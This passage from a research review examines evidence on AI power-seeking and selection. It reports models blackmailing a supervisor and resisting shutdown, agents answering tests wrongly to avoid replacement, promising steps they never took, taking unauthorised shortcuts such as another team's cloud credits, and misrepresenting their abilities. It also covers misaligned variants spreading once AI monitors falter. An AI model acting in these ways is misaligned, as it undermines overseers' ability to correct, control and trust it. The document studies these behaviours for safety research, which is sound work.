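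*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds one kind of power by modelling a bargain between people and AI over shared resources. People have leverage if the AI needs what they supply or if they can harm it when bargaining fails. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two sources of leverage together exceed the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 20% of the resources. If the AI would lose 10% of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 5%, their leverage is 15%, so the AI would not accept any agreement that left them as well off as before.

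Leverage is much closer than POWER to what people fear losing, because it concerns what each side can do to the other. But "alignment" also changes meaning between models. Mohseni uses it for the weight an AI gives to human welfare in its choices, while Lo and Zhao use it for how often an instance provides a service, so a threshold from one model can't serve as a premise in the other.

Mohseni's model also includes selection among AI variants, which grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves some resources to people and a misaligned one leaves none, so the misaligned variant spreads unless the average sanction against it is at least as large as the share the aligned one gives away. If aligned variants leave people 10% of their resources, and monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and confiscate half of what they have, the average sanction is 15% and misaligned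 variants die out when they are rare. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they catch a smaller share of misaligned variants as these spread. Once misaligned variants make up more than a third of the population, the average sanction falls below 10% and they take over.

Keeping resources is a measurable trait, but much of the argument depends on the assumption that keeping them leads to growth. Mohseni counts lost customers as a sanction, so a market could supply the missing 10% without monitors if customers notice which systems give them nothing and are able to leave.

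## What experiments on AI systems measure

Population models assume that AI systems have certain traits and calculate whether those traits would spread. Experiments on real systems can test both the assumption and the prediction, but most test only one. A presence experiment measures how often systems show a trait under given conditions. In a selection experiment, researchers copy some systems more than others and measure whether this makes the trait more common. If a quarter of today's agents resist shutdown, that share could rise or fall in a later generation, depending on which agents people copy.

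Most experiments on power-seeking and self-preservation have measured presence. The clearest selection experiments have studied other traits, such as generosity and accuracy.

### From answers to actions

In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, AI agents play 134 text adventure games. A language model labelled the scenes in advance, for example by whether a choice harms someone or gives the player's character more power. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, though they could steer agents towards less harmful play. The benchmark's labels imply a broad definition of power-seeking, because gaining power counts even if the game awards points for it. An agent that becomes king for the points may be doing what its designers trained it to do, in which case it wouldn't meet Carlsmith's definition of misaligned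 power-seeking.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) applied Carlsmith's definition to the evidence of the time and found no public example that met it. Language models had given answers expressing a wish for power or resources, but Hadshar pointed out that this is not the same as seeking them, since a model may only be imitating text from its training data.

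By 2025, researchers were giving models tools and recording what they did. In one experiment, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

### Shutdown and conflicting instructions

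*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, reports a much larger test, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

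According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

These models may have been trying to survive or to finish the maths. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar test, with 1,000 episodes for each version.

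| Instructions to the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking through the files, so the first figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of instructions. The tests did not include Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most.

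A reader and one of the researchers disagreed about what this showed. The reader argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence, because they saw that staying on would help them finish, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. The researcher distinguished a "narrow" tendency to avoid shutdown when it would interrupt the current task from a "general" tendency to stay on whenever there is a choice. He or she thought the narrow one was enough to explain the results. The last row of the table counts against the general tendency, because the models shut down without resisting once they had nothing left to do. This is less reassuring about agents whose tasks last for months, because they would nearly always have something left to do.

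### Newer tests of self-preservation

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team. Each task came in eight versions, and the researchers ran each model three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the computer, so the score didn't depend on a model's description of its actions.

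Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in about 17% of their runs, while the other eight averaged about 2%. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues define the behaviour by the type of action and make no claim about its cause. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so a run could count as showing the behaviour even if the model broke no rule. The effect of blocking the official procedure is consistent with models pursuing their assigned task.

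Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates of self-preservation when a simulated person asked agents to make decisions about the agents themselves. They define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, for whatever reason. Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, and in 70% of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

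The definition includes some mild behaviour, such as protesting and then complying, or handing the decision back to the person who delegated it. Handing the decision back made up 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and could be quite reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in who or what would be worse off.

| Behaviour | First version | Second version |
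|---|---|---|
| Answering a test wrongly on purpose | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
| Resisting an instruction to uninstall itself | 10% in the ordinary case | 54% if its memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes |
| Resisting a cost cut | 51% if the cut removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

The top row is good evidence that some agents act differently when their own future is at stake. But in the middle row, most of the resistance protects the clinic, and in the bottom row, agents defend a tool at least as often as themselves. A single rate of "self-preservation" combines all three results.

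### One behaviour, several explanations

Role-play is another possible explanation. In the maths test, Gemini sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. It did so in 33% of the episodes in which it failed to comply immediately. When it was instructed in advance to comply, there were fewer failures, but it raised the possibility in 89% of them. The blackmail experiment showed the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of samples when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was a test. In their own experiments, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Suspecting a test can accompany either more resistance or less, so researchers can't correct for it by adjusting every result in the same direction.

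Whether a model that avoids shutdown is "seeking power" depends on the explanation and on the definition.

| Why the model avoids shutdown | Ngo and colleagues' broad power-seeking | Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking | Boudry and Friederich's selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is pursuing its assigned task | Yes | Only if a flawed objective makes it override what its designers intended | No |
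| It misunderstands conflicting instructions | Yes | No, because this is a mistake | No |
| It is playing a role or solving a supposed puzzle | Yes | Doubtful, because it may have no objective beyond the role | No |
| It is protecting people who depend on it | Yes | Only if its designers did not intend this and its objective is flawed | No |
| It values its own existence unconditionally | Yes | Yes, if its designers did not intend this | Yes |

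Shutdown tests can fill in the first column fairly easily, but the other columns require evidence about causes. Zhang and colleagues obtained some of this evidence by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Stated reasons can be misleading, but here the agents' behaviour changed along with them.

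This method resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which identifies a system's goals by changing the consequences of its actions. When the researchers replaced deletion with restriction, Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the required outcome less often, by 39 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour barely changed, whichever of eight features they altered. Gemini had the highest rate of self-preservation, but its results therefore give little evidence that concern for its own fate was the cause.

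Models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on this "peer preservation", which increased when models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models might be copying human instincts to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either way, the behaviour isn't selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense. It might benefit a lineage if the protected models were close copies, as Hamilton's rule describes, but testing whether the behaviour occurs can't determine whether it would spread.

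The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion that Lo and Zhao cite, may count as power-seeking under a broad behavioural definition. Under Carlsmith's definition, they count only if flawed objectives caused them.

### An outer loop that changed what was learned

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave a clear early demonstration of selection in much simpler systems. Learners played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma against their own past choices, so the reward in each round depended on the current choice and the previous one.

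| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 but lowers the next round's by 1, so constant defection earns −1/2 per round, while constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers designed the learners to consider only the current reward, which should make them defect every time, and ordinary learners did defect.

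The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which repeatedly replaced the worst-performing fifth of learners with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. The reward stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often came to cooperate. Lineages that cooperated performed better, so the outer loop copied them, even though the inner learning process favoured defection.

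A second experiment supports this explanation. Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different instances of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation then fell almost to the level of ordinary learners. In terms of the Price equation, the rotation weakened the covariance between cooperating and leaving copies.

They distinguish three stages of an incentive. It is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learning process would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. The incentive to cooperate was present throughout, but the outer loop revealed it. They define cooperation narrowly, as a learner helping its own future self, so the result isn't evidence that selection favours helping people.

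Finding the trait also does not prove that selection among learners produced it. Another learning method, with no outer loop, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs because it did not separate the effect of its current choice from that of its previous one. An outer loop that adjusted learners without copying the best ones could also produce cooperation. Identifying what copying contributes requires comparing results with and without it.

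In a simulated news service, the outer loop made recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Changing readers is one way to make them easier to predict. Rotating the learners had worked in the small game, but it did not prevent this in the more complicated news simulation.

### Generations of language-model agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied selection for generosity. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources so that the recipient got twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice and wrote their own strategies. The process ran for ten generations. The paper defines cooperation as acting for mutual benefit despite a chance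 to gain at others' expense, so an observer can identify it without counting how often a strategy is copied.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Initial generosity also seemed to matter. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

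The trend alone doesn't show that selection favoured generosity. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. That change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation rather than the selection term. The results also show some sign of selection, since survivors were increasingly generous in six generations of the best Claude run and in only two of the best GPT-4o run. But the prompt told agents that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

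Some experiments use the language of evolution but measure only whether a behaviour is present. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents stopped attacking one another when they had to compete for mates instead of survival. The paper attributes all the behaviour to what the language model learned in pretraining. If so, the agents were responding to a new situation, and the result doesn't show that peaceful agents outbred aggressive ones.

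In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selection acts on users' choices of model and general approach. Less successful users imitate more successful ones over 2,000 simulated generations. The models themselves could stay the same throughout, so a result would show which choices users copy.

### Selection by audiences and markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied selection among messages. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the new messages for misleading or harmful content, with these results for that version:

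| Content | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the third row. The bottom row shows a 29% decrease with the same method and task, so training for approval does not always make a model less truthful. The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

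"Disinformation" here describes the text and doesn't require an intention to deceive. One post counted because it reported 80 deaths when the source reported at least 78. The audience selected messages, and training then changed a single model, much as in Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model. No lineages of models competed. The trained models had also had more training than the originals. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of extra training from the effect of the audience's preferences.

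*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a neutral comparison. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, which are each agent's standing instructions. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were modified copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced. The neutral version had no money, and chance decided which agents disappeared and which left copies. The researchers ran each version ten times.

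| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent in the second market started with 1,000 units, spent one unit per token and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. An agent that used 309 tokens per round lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that told agents to be silent and fast therefore spread. Accuracy collapsed, although wrong answers earned no more than right ones, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes.

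In the neutral row, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, apparently because rewriting a prompt tended to make it more thorough. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant. Compared with the neutral result, selection raised final accuracy by 27 points in the first market and lowered it by 57 in the second. These are rough estimates because the neutral version replaced agents more often than the first market did.

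This experiment comes close to passing all four tests for a selection claim. Accuracy can be measured without counting copies, the agents varied in it, new agents inherited modified prompts, and the word "accuracy" kept its meaning. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled out strategic behaviour by never telling the agents about the payments or bankruptcy. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to Hendrycks's selfish AI. Those agents spread at their customers' expense, but they had no motive to do so, and the first market produced the opposite behaviour from the same starting prompt.

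Competition can also change agents without any selection among them. As Pilgrim and colleagues recount, Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Each agent adapted individually, so this shows that deception can help agents win contracts, not that honest lineages died out.

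### How to test a selection claim

A similar design could test a claim about power. For example, someone might predict that customers who judge agents by results and price will select for agents that keep access they no longer need. Access is a good place to start because agents in the *SurvAIval* experiments resisted giving up access or computing resources more than anything else, in 69% of episodes. A study could have five parts:

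1. *Score the trait in advance.* After each of 100 finished tasks, the owner asks the agent to give up a password or an account. The trait value is the share of tasks after which the system's records show that the agent still has access. The agent's own report isn't enough, because in 35% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent promised a step and never took it.
2. *Check for variation.* The researchers assemble 100 agents with different prompts or training, and score each one twice to confirm that the differences between them are stable.
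3. *Fix a copying rule.* Customers see only results and prices. In every round, modified copies of the 20 most popular agents replace the 20 least popular. Nobody uses the trait scores to decide what to copy.
4. *Run a neutral population.* It has the same starting agents, the same method of modification and the same number of replacements, but chance decides which agents leave copies.
5. *Measure every generation.* The researchers score all new agents on fresh tasks and repeat the whole experiment at least ten times, because agents in the same run are relatives and don't provide independent evidence.

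The Price equation then separates the causes of any change. Suppose agents in the first generation keep access after an average of 20% of tasks. If we count each agent once for every copy it leaves, including itself if it survives, that average becomes 23%. The next generation averages 26%. Selection accounts for the rise from 20% to 23%, and changes during copying account for the rest. In the neutral population, the effect of selection should average zero over many runs, but changes during copying might still shift the average.

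The researchers could also measure at the start whether agents that keep access get better results. If so, selection for results could spread the habit of keeping access even if no customer wants it, just as charging for tokens reduced accuracy. In another version of the study, customers could see which agents had kept access. If the habit spread only when customers couldn't see it, the cause would be poor information rather than competition itself. The scoring tasks should stay secret in both versions, since agents that deceive their evaluators can spread alongside capable ones, as in Harris's model.

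A rise in the trait would support a claim about keeping access under that copying rule. To conclude that customers select for power-seeking more generally, researchers would also have to score other behaviours in advance, such as acquiring money and resisting replacement, and find that selection increases them together in the same lineages.
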